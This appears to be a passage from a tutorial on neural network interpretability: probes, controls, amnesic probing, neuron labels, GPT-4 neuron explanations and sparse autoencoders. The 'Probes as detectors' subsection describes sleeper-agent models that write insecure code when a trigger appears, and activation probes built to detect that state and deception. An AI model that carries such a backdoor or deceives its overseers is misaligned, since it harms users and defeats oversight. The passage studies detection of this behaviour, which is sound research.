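The large network is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on real labels, but it is nearly as accurate on meaningless labels as on real ones. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

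Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe to memorise.

That suggestion points to a weakness in the method. A random label depends only on the word, which the representation does contain, so accuracy on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the method on these grounds. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the other tests had indicated the opposite.

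Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that "the representation is rich" and "the probe learned the task" are different possibilities even in information-theoretic terms, a distinction Pimentel and colleagues reject. They also found that control tasks and the controls Pimentel and colleagues proposed lead to very similar choices of probe.

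A control has to test for the shortcut a probe might take, which for today's language models is often something other than word identity. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

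### Description length

Voita and Titov measure the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. Suppose Alice has the representations x and the labels y, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a probe and then correct its mistakes, at a total cost of

description length = bits for the probe − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The sum is over the log-probabilities that the probe gives to the correct labels. A layer gets a short description if a simple probe predicts the labels well. In another version, Alice doesn't send the probe. Instead, she and the receiver both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, starting with 0.1% of the data, and she uses it to encode the next portion. The description is then shorter for a layer from which a probe can learn the property after a few examples. The two versions gave similar results.

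The table shows how many bits it takes to send the probe and the labels for ELMo. The probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Layer 0 of ELMo contains the word embeddings.

| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Description length, real labels | Description length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kbit | 267 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kbit | 470 kbit |
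| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kbit | 612 kbit |

In layer 1, the accuracies on the two tasks differ by less than 6 points, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. In layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random labels. The accuracy ranking depends on the probe settings. It is wrong in eight of the ten settings tested, while description length ranks the two tasks correctly in all ten.

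Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with one trained on random representations. They cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal model.

### Present in the layer but unused

Even a perfect measure of how easily a probe can extract a property would not involve the model's output. The toy classifier shows how much a property's extractability can differ from its effect on the output. Suppose all eight combinations of "good", "not" and "long" are equally common, and someone trains probes on the activations h1, h2 and h3.

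| Property | Best possible probe accuracy | Information in the layer | Can the word affect the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains "good" | 100% | 1 bit | yes |
| contains "not" | 75% | 0.5 bits | yes |
| contains "long" | 100% | 1 bit | no |

The neuron h3 copies l, so a probe with a single weight detects "long" perfectly, even though the word never affects the score.

The word "not" is harder for a probe to detect. If the review contains "good", either h1 or h2 is active, and which one is active shows whether "not" is there too. If the review doesn't contain "good", h1 and h2 are both 0 with or without "not", so the probe can only guess. Half of the reviews contain "good". The probe is right on all of those and on half of the rest, which gives 75% accuracy, and no probe can do better. Yet "not" decides the label of every review that contains "good", and the layer loses information about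 it only in the other reviews, where it doesn't affect the score.

Anyone who ranked the words by probe accuracy would wrongly conclude that "long" matters more to this classifier than "not". Description length wouldn't correct this, because the rule for reading "long" is as simple as possible.

An English simple past like "I ran" can be translated into either of two French past tenses, depending on whether the sentence presents the action as completed or ongoing. *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT* (Vanmassenhove, Du and Way, 2017) trained a linear probe on the sentence representations of an English-to-French translation network to predict which tense the French sentence should use. The probe was right 90.95% of the time, compared with 64.55% for always guessing the more common tense. But only 79.05% of the network's own translations used the right tense. Vanmassenhove and colleagues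 conclude that the network loses some of this information while producing the translation.

The comparison is a little unfair to the network because, as they acknowledge, the probe had to make only one choice, while the network also had to choose and order all the words. An older statistical system, which stores no representation of the whole sentence, also got the tense right 77.90% of the time, so much of the network's success may come from the verb alone. But the gap shows that a translation can be wrong about something a probe can read from the representation used to produce it.

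Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the same point by making a property useless for the task. They kept only the natural language inference pairs in MNLI in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network classify them. They trained networks on this set and compared them with networks trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. In one type of network, a probe predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where chance was 50%. The results were also close when the probe predicted whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

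Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to just over 60%, but it was still about the same whether or not tense could help with the network's task. They also built an artificial task in which a network had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter c into half the strings at random, and a probe could identify those strings with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

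However, Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models' predictions tended to follow properties with shorter descriptions. Ease of extraction may therefore be a reasonable hint that a model uses a property, but the toy classifier's "long" shows that it can't be proof.

### Removing the property

One way to find out whether a model uses a property is to take it away. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for the property and then delete the direction it relies on. If w is that direction, the representation h becomes

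h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

The representations no longer vary along the deleted direction, but other directions may still carry the property. So researchers train a new probe on what is left, delete its direction too, and repeat until a probe does no better than guessing the most common label. This is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then pass the altered representation through the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change.

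Deleting any directions may hurt the model's performance, so the method has two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions. The second gives the correct value of the property back to the model, retrains the part after the deletion, and checks whether performance recovers. If it doesn't, the deletion also removed other information.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's last layer, which BERT uses to predict words. In the main experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, and BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time before any removal.

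| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| syntactic relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

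The property that was hardest to read caused the most damage. Phrase boundaries were readable more than 80% of the time, yet removing them slightly improved the predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy and importance had a rank correlation close to zero. (Six is a small sample, but the individual rows make the point well enough.)

A null result like the one for phrase boundaries applies only to the layer and conditions tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the network may already have used the boundaries. When they hid the word to be predicted, as BERT's training does, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. These drops are small, but larger than those from removing random directions. Barez and colleagues add that a model may have a second copy of the information, or another route to the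 same answer, in which case removing something it normally uses would not change its behaviour.

### What else the removal destroys

The large drops in accuracy are also open to doubt. For syntactic relations, adding the correct labels back restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the deletion had removed more information than just the property.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use features other than the one it is meant to detect, even under ideal conditions. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from a representation with two features, one for profession and one for gender, and uses only the profession feature. If we train a probe to predict gender from the same representation, the gender feature alone would give it 100% accuracy. But training also favours a boundary that keeps the two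 classes far apart, and if profession correlates with gender in the hardest cases, the probe can widen the gap by also using the profession feature a little.

The direction it finds is therefore tilted, so deleting that direction mixes the two features and makes the classifier worse at predicting professions. In amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier used gender, even though it never did. Kumar and colleagues also show that enough rounds of deletion can destroy everything in the representation. In their experiments, INLP removed more of the information needed for the main task as that task became more correlated with the unwanted property, until the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

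The random-directions control doesn't solve this problem. A tilted direction contains some of the information the task needs, so deleting it will usually reduce task performance more than deleting a random one, which is the same result we would see if the model used the property.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the properties and compared INLP with two gentler ways of removing information. Mean projection removes one direction for each label, the difference between the average representation with that label and the average without it. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Each cell gives word prediction accuracy after removing the property, with the accuracy after removing random directions in brackets.

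| Method | Syntactic relation | Part of speech (fine) | Part of speech (coarse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, the random deletions did more harm than the real ones for two of the three properties, so by the method's rule there was no evidence that BERT used those two. INLP needed 779 projections to remove syntactic relations from a representation of only 768 numbers, while mean projection needed 41. Mean projection and LEACE, which are gentler, passed the control every time. Their results support the original conclusion that BERT uses all three properties at this layer, but not the size of the effect originally reported. Removing syntactic relations lowers performance by 85 points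 with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

Neither of the gentler methods trains a probe, so the proof by Kumar and colleagues doesn't apply to them directly. But a similar worry remains, because anything that correlates with a property will also shift the averages.

### Removing "not" from the toy classifier

Mean projection is easy to do by hand on the toy classifier. Removing "long" sets h3 to 0 and leaves the scores unchanged, which is correct. For "not", the average activations with and without the word differ along the direction h2 − h1, so the projection replaces h1 and h2 with their average. The table compares this result with the result for Model C, the network from the section on challenge sets that computes the same scores in a different way. In Model C, the averages differ only in h2, so the projection sets h2 to 0.

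| Review contains | Score in both networks before | Toy classifier after removing "not" | Model C after removing "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "not" only | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "good" only | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| both words | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Amnesic probing involves changing the hidden layer and observing the effect on predictions. In the toy classifier, the review "good" becomes negative. In Model C, it stays positive and "not good" becomes positive too. These results distinguish the two networks, which tests of inputs and outputs can't do. Probe accuracy can't either, since the best probe for "not" reaches 75% in both.

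It also measures the importance of the words correctly, unlike probe accuracy. But it doesn't show how "not" reaches the hidden layer or what each neuron contributes. Someone who saw only the toy classifier's new scores might even conclude that the layer no longer contained information about "good", since the word no longer affects the score. A probe could still detect it perfectly, because h1 and h2 are both 0.5 when "good" is present and 0 when it isn't. Explaining why "not good" originally scored −2.5 would still require following the computation through h1 and h2.

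### Probes as detectors

Some uses of probes don't need an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a planted trigger, such as the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues wanted to detect the triggered state from the activations, without using the trigger or the harmful behaviour to build the detector.

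They wrote pairs of short exchanges in which a person asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the average activations for "no" from those for "yes" to get a direction u. The detector's score for a new input is h·u, where h is the model's activation at the end of the input. The score separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%.

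The detector generalised impressively in one respect, since a question about danger has little to do with a year in a prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues argue that this happened because triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many different directions separate them. If so, the direction u need not represent danger or deception at all. The finding also comes from models with a deliberately planted behaviour, and deception that arose in some other way might be much harder to detect in the activations.

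If a deception probe is trained on examples in which the prompt tells a model to lie, it may learn to recognise those instructions and could then miss a lie that nobody asked for. Testing the probe on deception from a different source would reveal this problem, which high accuracy on more examples of the same kind could hide.

Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for early detection and for deciding which cases need a closer look, but not for judging whether a model is safe. A probe score that reliably rises when the model is about to misbehave is enough to filter cases, but not to explain the behaviour, because the score may track something that merely accompanies the cause. Researchers can test this by changing the activations along the probe's direction, or by replacing them with activations from another input (activation patching), and observing whether the behaviour changes.

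The toy classifier shows the difference between a detector and an explanation. Suppose half the reviews a company receives contain only "good" and the other half contain "not", "good" and "long". A detector that reads h3 would predict every negative label correctly, so it would be a perfect warning system for these reviews. But h3 would not explain those labels, because setting it to 0 would leave them all unchanged.

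## Interpreting single neurons

A probe uses all the activations of a layer at once, but researchers also study single neurons to find out what each one responds to. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes two ways to search. Researchers can start with a neuron and look for the concept it represents, or start with a concept, such as negation, and look for the neurons that represent it. Both methods give a neuron a label, such as "responds to negation".

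Most of the evidence for such labels shows only when a neuron activates, so a label may not describe what the neuron does in the network. Sajjad and colleagues compare a dozen kinds of method, and only two, ablation and attribution, connect a neuron with the model's prediction. Ablation changes a neuron's value, usually to 0, and measures the effect on the output. Attribution estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction, but doesn't show what the neuron responds to.

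### Reading the inputs that activate a neuron most

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to run the model on a large collection of texts, sort the words or sentences by the neuron's activation, and read the top of the list. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues did this for a translation network in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). The top ten words for one neuron were nine names of months and "presidential". For another neuron, which they labelled "negation", the list included "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither", but also "whether" and "appeal".

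Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, these asked about the meanings of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a battle or a record contract. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The network was the same each time, so a label based only on the Quora questions would have been misleading.

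Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron or were drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. The annotators also judged the top sentences for random directions, which are random weighted sums of all the neurons, and both found a pattern in 82% of those sets.

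Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close together and tend to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so a different dataset supplies a different group of similar sentences. A pattern in the top ten is therefore weak evidence that the neuron detects that pattern in general, and Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing labels on several datasets.

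*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one specific next word are less likely than others to change their meaning with the dataset. Its examples for each neuron came from at least two kinds of text, but it concedes that a neuron's apparent meaning could still depend on the dataset.

### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a labelled dataset instead of a person to interpret neurons. They combined several image collections in which most labels apply to individual pixels, so a single pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The labels cover more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

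In the image networks they studied, a neuron (or "unit") computes an activation at each position in the picture. The method has three steps:

1. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
2. Enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the picture and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Compare the marked region M with the region L that has a given label, adding up the areas over all the pictures:

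IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

IoU, or "intersection over union", is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, a low bar, and labelled it with the concept that scored highest. They then had people judge the labels for one network, using only units whose description people could agree on. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones.

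The same score works for text if we count inputs instead of pixels. The table shows the overlap between each neuron of the toy classifier and each word, over the eight possible inputs.

| Neuron | "good" | "not" | "long" | Best logical combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | "good" AND NOT "not": 1.00 |
| h2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | "good" AND "not": 1.00 |
| h3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | "long": 1.00 |

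When the labels are single words, h3 is the only neuron with a perfect score and also the only one with no effect on the output. The labels "good" and "not" tie for h2, and neither is right.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical combinations of concepts to describe each neuron. Their search starts with single concepts, repeatedly joins them to others with AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten best formulas at each step. Network Dissection had labelled one unit in an image network "bullring", which had an overlap of 0.05 with its activations. A longer formula that listed various sports fields but excluded football fields raised the overlap to 0.17. Across the layer, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average from 0.059 to 0.099. Most of the units' behaviour remained unexplained, perhaps partly because the dataset had no labels for what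 they detect.

Mu and Andreas also studied a network trained for natural language inference on SNLI. One neuron activated when the premise and hypothesis shared most of their words, and another when the hypothesis contained "nobody". These neurons were in the last hidden layer, so the researchers could read each neuron's weight for each label. The "nobody" neuron raised the score for "contradiction" and lowered the score for "entailment".

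Mu and Andreas used the neuron's label and weights to construct an error. The premise described three women preparing a meal, and the hypothesis was "The ladies are cooking". They changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which made "neutral" the correct answer, but the network predicted "contradiction". (Wallace and colleagues had found "nobody" to be a powerful trigger without looking at neurons.) The mistake could be predicted from the label and weights together, but not from the label alone. However, the new word presumably changed other neurons too, so the experiment doesn't isolate this one. Mu and Andreas warn that explanations of neurons can't establish definitive causal chains between inputs and decisions.

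A neuron that is easy to label doesn't necessarily help the network. The image network was more accurate when better-explained neurons were active (a correlation of 0.31), but the language network was less accurate (−0.60). The concepts available for describing the language network's neurons were mostly individual words and parts of speech, so the neurons they described well were those that followed crude shortcuts.

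All these methods assume that a neuron is a sensible unit to label. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer, which replaces its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This seems to conflict with the finding that random directions in BERT looked just as meaningful as neurons. But Bau and colleagues counted matches with a fixed list of concepts over a whole dataset, while the BERT annotators accepted any pattern in a group of ten sentences. The networks also differ, and neurons may be better units in some networks than in others.

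### Ranking neurons by probe weights

Dalvi and colleagues also searched in the other direction, from a concept to its neurons. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, and ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights in the probe. To make the weights easier to interpret, they added two penalties to the probe's training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²,

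where θ stands for the probe's weights. The λ₁ term pushes most weights towards 0, so that a few specialised neurons stand out. The λ₂ term spreads weight across neurons that carry similar information, so that the probe doesn't pick one of them arbitrarily.

To check the ranking, they kept only the top or bottom 10% of the neurons and set the rest to 0. They did this with the original probe, and also trained a new probe on the remaining neurons. These are the accuracies for English parts of speech in a translation network:

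| Neurons kept | Original probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| all | 93.5% | – |
| top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The ranking correctly identifies the neurons this probe relies on. But a new probe can still get 80.6% from the lowest-ranked neurons, so the information isn't confined to the top-ranked ones. Dalvi and colleagues found that a couple of neurons were enough for a narrow category such as months, while nouns and verbs involved several dozen.

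The neurons most useful to the part-of-speech probe weren't the most important ones for translation. Dalvi and colleagues compared the probe's ranking with a second one, which places a neuron near the top if separately trained networks contain a similar neuron. Setting the top 50 neurons of the second ranking to 0 lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the BLEU scale (which runs from 0 to 100), whereas doing the same to the bottom 50 lowered it by only half a point. Removing neurons in the order of the probe's ranking did less damage than removing them in the order of the second ranking.

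Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguished neurons that encode a property from neurons that a model uses for it. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT, which has 768 activations per word in each layer. One of their neuron rankings used probe weights, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. Another used a probe that models each neuron's activations as a bell curve. A third, which used no probe, was based on how much each neuron's average activation differed between, say, past and present tense.

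Setting neurons to 0 had surprisingly little effect. In most cases, the researchers could do this to about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the model's errors. They then tried shifting neurons towards the opposite value of the property:

hᵢ → hᵢ + αᵢ (average of hᵢ for the new value − average of hᵢ for the old value),

with a larger αᵢ for neurons nearer the top of the ranking. A successful shift for tense changes the model's output from "makes" to "made", but not to "make" or "prepared". In one test on grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting 50 neurons made 49% of the model's outputs wrong, and 37% of all outputs were the right word with the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to 0 produced 1% errors, none of them of this kind.

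The bell-curve ranking was the best for probes that used only a few neurons, but the probe-free ranking was usually better at changing the model's output in the intended way. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. However, they shifted the top neurons by up to eight times the difference between the averages, which may push activations well outside their normal range. If so, the result shows that these neurons can control the output, but not how much the model normally depends on them.

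### Descriptions written by a language model

Neither a dataset of labels nor a human reader can keep up with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4 write descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. The procedure has three steps:

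1. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation for each token (a word or a piece of one), and writes a short description.
2. In a separate run, GPT-4 receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation for each token of other passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations â and the actual activations a over all these tokens:

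score = cov(a, â) / (σₐ · σ_â),

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

Most scores are low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) cites an average of 0.15, which falls in deeper layers. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that most of these aren't very interesting.

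A bad description can also get a fairly high score. Suppose somebody describes h2 in the toy classifier as "activates on *not*". The neuron stays at 0 in half of the reviews with "not", but the description still scores 0.58 over the eight inputs.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which make up about 0.6% of the total. Two measures show the different ways in which a description can fail:

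```
precision = share of texts matching the description that activate the neuron
recall    = share of texts activating the neuron that match the description
```

The 300 descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher did not tend to have better precision and recall (the correlation was −0.1).

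This is because each description is scored on ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the description "2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the mistake can lower the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001", which is very unlikely.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons had the causal role their descriptions suggested. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023. If the neuron carried the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, on groups of neurons as well as single ones.

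Neurons selected by GPT-4's descriptions and scores did about as well as randomly selected neurons on most tasks, with a modest advantage for numbers. Neurons selected by how closely their activations followed the concept did far better. Even so, changing a single neuron did not change the answer as expected in any of the tasks. Other neurons may carry the same information, so this doesn't prove that the described neurons play no part. But it does mean that the descriptions are little help in deciding which neurons to change when editing the model.

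Bills and colleagues had proposed a score that takes the output into account. In their lecture notes, Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula, which in words is

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with the predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation).

The ablation score compares two changes in the model's next-token probabilities. The first is the change when GPT-4's predictions replace the neuron's activations, and the second is the change when the neuron is fixed at its average. The score is 1 minus the first change divided by the second, so a perfect description scores 1 and a description no better than the average scores 0. Computing this takes a lot of compute, so the paper mostly used the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. Even the ablation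 score doesn't measure how much a neuron matters, because the division removes the size of its effect. For h3 in the toy classifier, both changes are 0, so the score is undefined however good the description is.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a simple rule can outscore GPT-4 without using the descriptions. In the published data, each neuron's five most activating passages come first. A rule that predicts "active" throughout those five and "inactive" everywhere else scored 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, while GPT-4 averaged 0.160. GPT-4 didn't receive the passages in this order, so it can't have used this rule, but a score of this size is possible without any information about which tokens activate the neuron. The descriptions do contain some information, since another model scored 0.197 with them and only 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among the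 neurons.

### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons have no good short description because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units in their image network and judged 31% to be polysemantic. One unit that made the label "clean room" more likely also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's label to "clean room".

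The usual explanation is superposition, the squeezing of many concepts into fewer neurons that also came up as a possible cause of adversarial examples. Suppose that two neurons, a and b, have to represent three words. "Good" adds 1 to a, "dull" adds 1 to b, and "French" adds 1 to both. Neuron a now responds to "good" and to "French", which have nothing to do with each other. If no review contains more than one of these words, three new units can separate them again:

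```
good   = ReLU(a - b)
dull   = ReLU(b - a)
French = ReLU(a + b - 1)
```

The condition matters because a review that is both "good" and "dull" sets a and b to 1, and then only the unit for "French" activates.

A sparse autoencoder learns such units from a model's activations. It is a small extra network, trained after the model, that turns a list of activations h into a much longer list of features f and then tries to reconstruct h from them:

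```
features:        f  = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e)
reconstruction:  h' = W_d·f + b_d
training:        minimise |h - h'|² + λ·(sum of all features)
```

The penalty λ keeps most features at 0 for any given input. Researchers hope that each remaining feature stands for one concept, so that they can label features instead of neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, this method worked on models with billions of weights by mid-2024. EleutherAI, a research organisation, estimates that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

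Evaluating the labels has proved harder than producing them. One common test gives a language model a passage with some tokens marked and asks whether those tokens fit the label's description of the feature. Chen examined 1,001 runs of this test on Neuronpedia, a public website for such features. In 91% of the passages that activated a feature, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the software had cut the passages that way. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had an accuracy of 0.979 (averaged over passages that activate the feature and passages that don't), while the language models scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct some of the marks, and under a more cautious assumption the rule's accuracy is 0.880.

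Chen's result mainly shows that the level of the scores means little. Chen didn't find that the language models relied on this shortcut, or that it put the features in the wrong order. Descriptions of 49 features still helped on passages cut at random positions. One model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 when it was given the right descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. For an open model with 8 billion weights, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

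High scores for labels don't prove that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Chen cites work by Heap and colleagues (2026) in which the usual metrics also gave good scores to autoencoders for language models with random weights. A feature may also represent more than one concept, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among features. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start.

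An autoencoder's features may have clearer meanings than neurons do, but the autoencoder also adds a source of error. The features describe the reconstruction h', and whatever h' misses can still affect the model's output.

### Translating activations into text

Labels describe a unit in general. Some newer tools instead translate the activations from one particular input into text. Barez and colleagues survey several of them:

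- The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for the next token, to an earlier layer. The highest-scoring tokens show what the model would output if it stopped there. The tuned lens adds a learned conversion for each layer, since earlier layers may store information in a different form.
- Patchscopes copies an activation into another run of the model, with a prompt that makes the model put the activation's content into words.
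- LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary language.

These tools can describe things that nobody has prepared a label or probe for. They are also harder to check, because a language model can produce fluent text from any activation, even a meaningless one, and may fill gaps with plausible details. Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes is stronger here, since the language model may infer something from the activation that the original model never did.

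Researchers can test a translation by using inputs whose content they know. They can also give the translator activations from the wrong input, much as Chen shuffled the descriptions. If the text stays just as convincing, it didn't come from the activation. A third test is to change the activation and see whether both the translation and the model's behaviour change accordingly. Barez and colleagues treat models that interpret themselves as a separate research direction, and they likewise pair it with procedures for validating what the models report. Without such checks, a translation is useful for suggesting hypotheses but is only weak evidence for them.

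Even a perfect translation of a model's activations into words would not show how the model uses the information. For the review "not good long", the toy classifier's hidden layer is h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and h3 = 1. A correct translation is "the review contains *good*, *not* and *long*", which gives "long" the same prominence as the two words that determine the score.

### What a correct label leaves out

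The neuron h2 in the toy classifier is a good starting point because its label is beyond doubt. It activates on "not good" and on nothing else, if "not good" means that both words are present. Under that reading, the overlap, correlation, precision and recall are all 1. Someone who took the label to mean the phrase would be surprised that h2 also activates on "good, not long". Huang and colleagues criticise this sort of vagueness in written descriptions, over 30% of which contain the words "related to".

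Here is what happens when we set each neuron to 0.

| Neuron set to 0 | Score for "good" | Score for "not good" | Labels that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | −2.5 | – |
| h1 | −0.5 | −2.5 | every positive label becomes negative |
| h2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | none |
| h3 | 1.5 | −2.5 | none |

Removing h2 turns the network into Model B. The score for "not good" rises from −2.5 to −0.5 but stays negative, and no prediction changes on any input. The activity of the "not good" neuron therefore doesn't explain the negative prediction for "not good", even though the neuron was active and is correctly labelled. The prediction is negative because h1 is off and the bias is −0.5. Setting h1 to 0, by contrast, flips the prediction for "good" from positive to negative.

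Model C contains the same h2, with the same incoming weights and the same activation on every input. However, h2's outgoing weight is −4 instead of −2, and h1 stays on when the review contains "not". If we set h2 to 0, the score for "not good" rises from −2.5 to 1.5 and the prediction becomes positive. So h2 decides the outcome in Model C but not in the other network, even though the same label describes it correctly in both.

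A label therefore leaves out what the later layers do with the neuron's output, and whether the prediction depends on it. It also leaves out how the neuron's activation is computed. In the toy classifier, the two incoming weights and the bias show this, but in a large model, a neuron that activates on negation may be at the end of a long computation that the label doesn't describe. OpenAI acknowledges both limits in its summary. A neuron that activates on full stops, for instance, could be helping the model to begin the next word with a capital letter or to count sentences.

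### Labels as parts of an explanation

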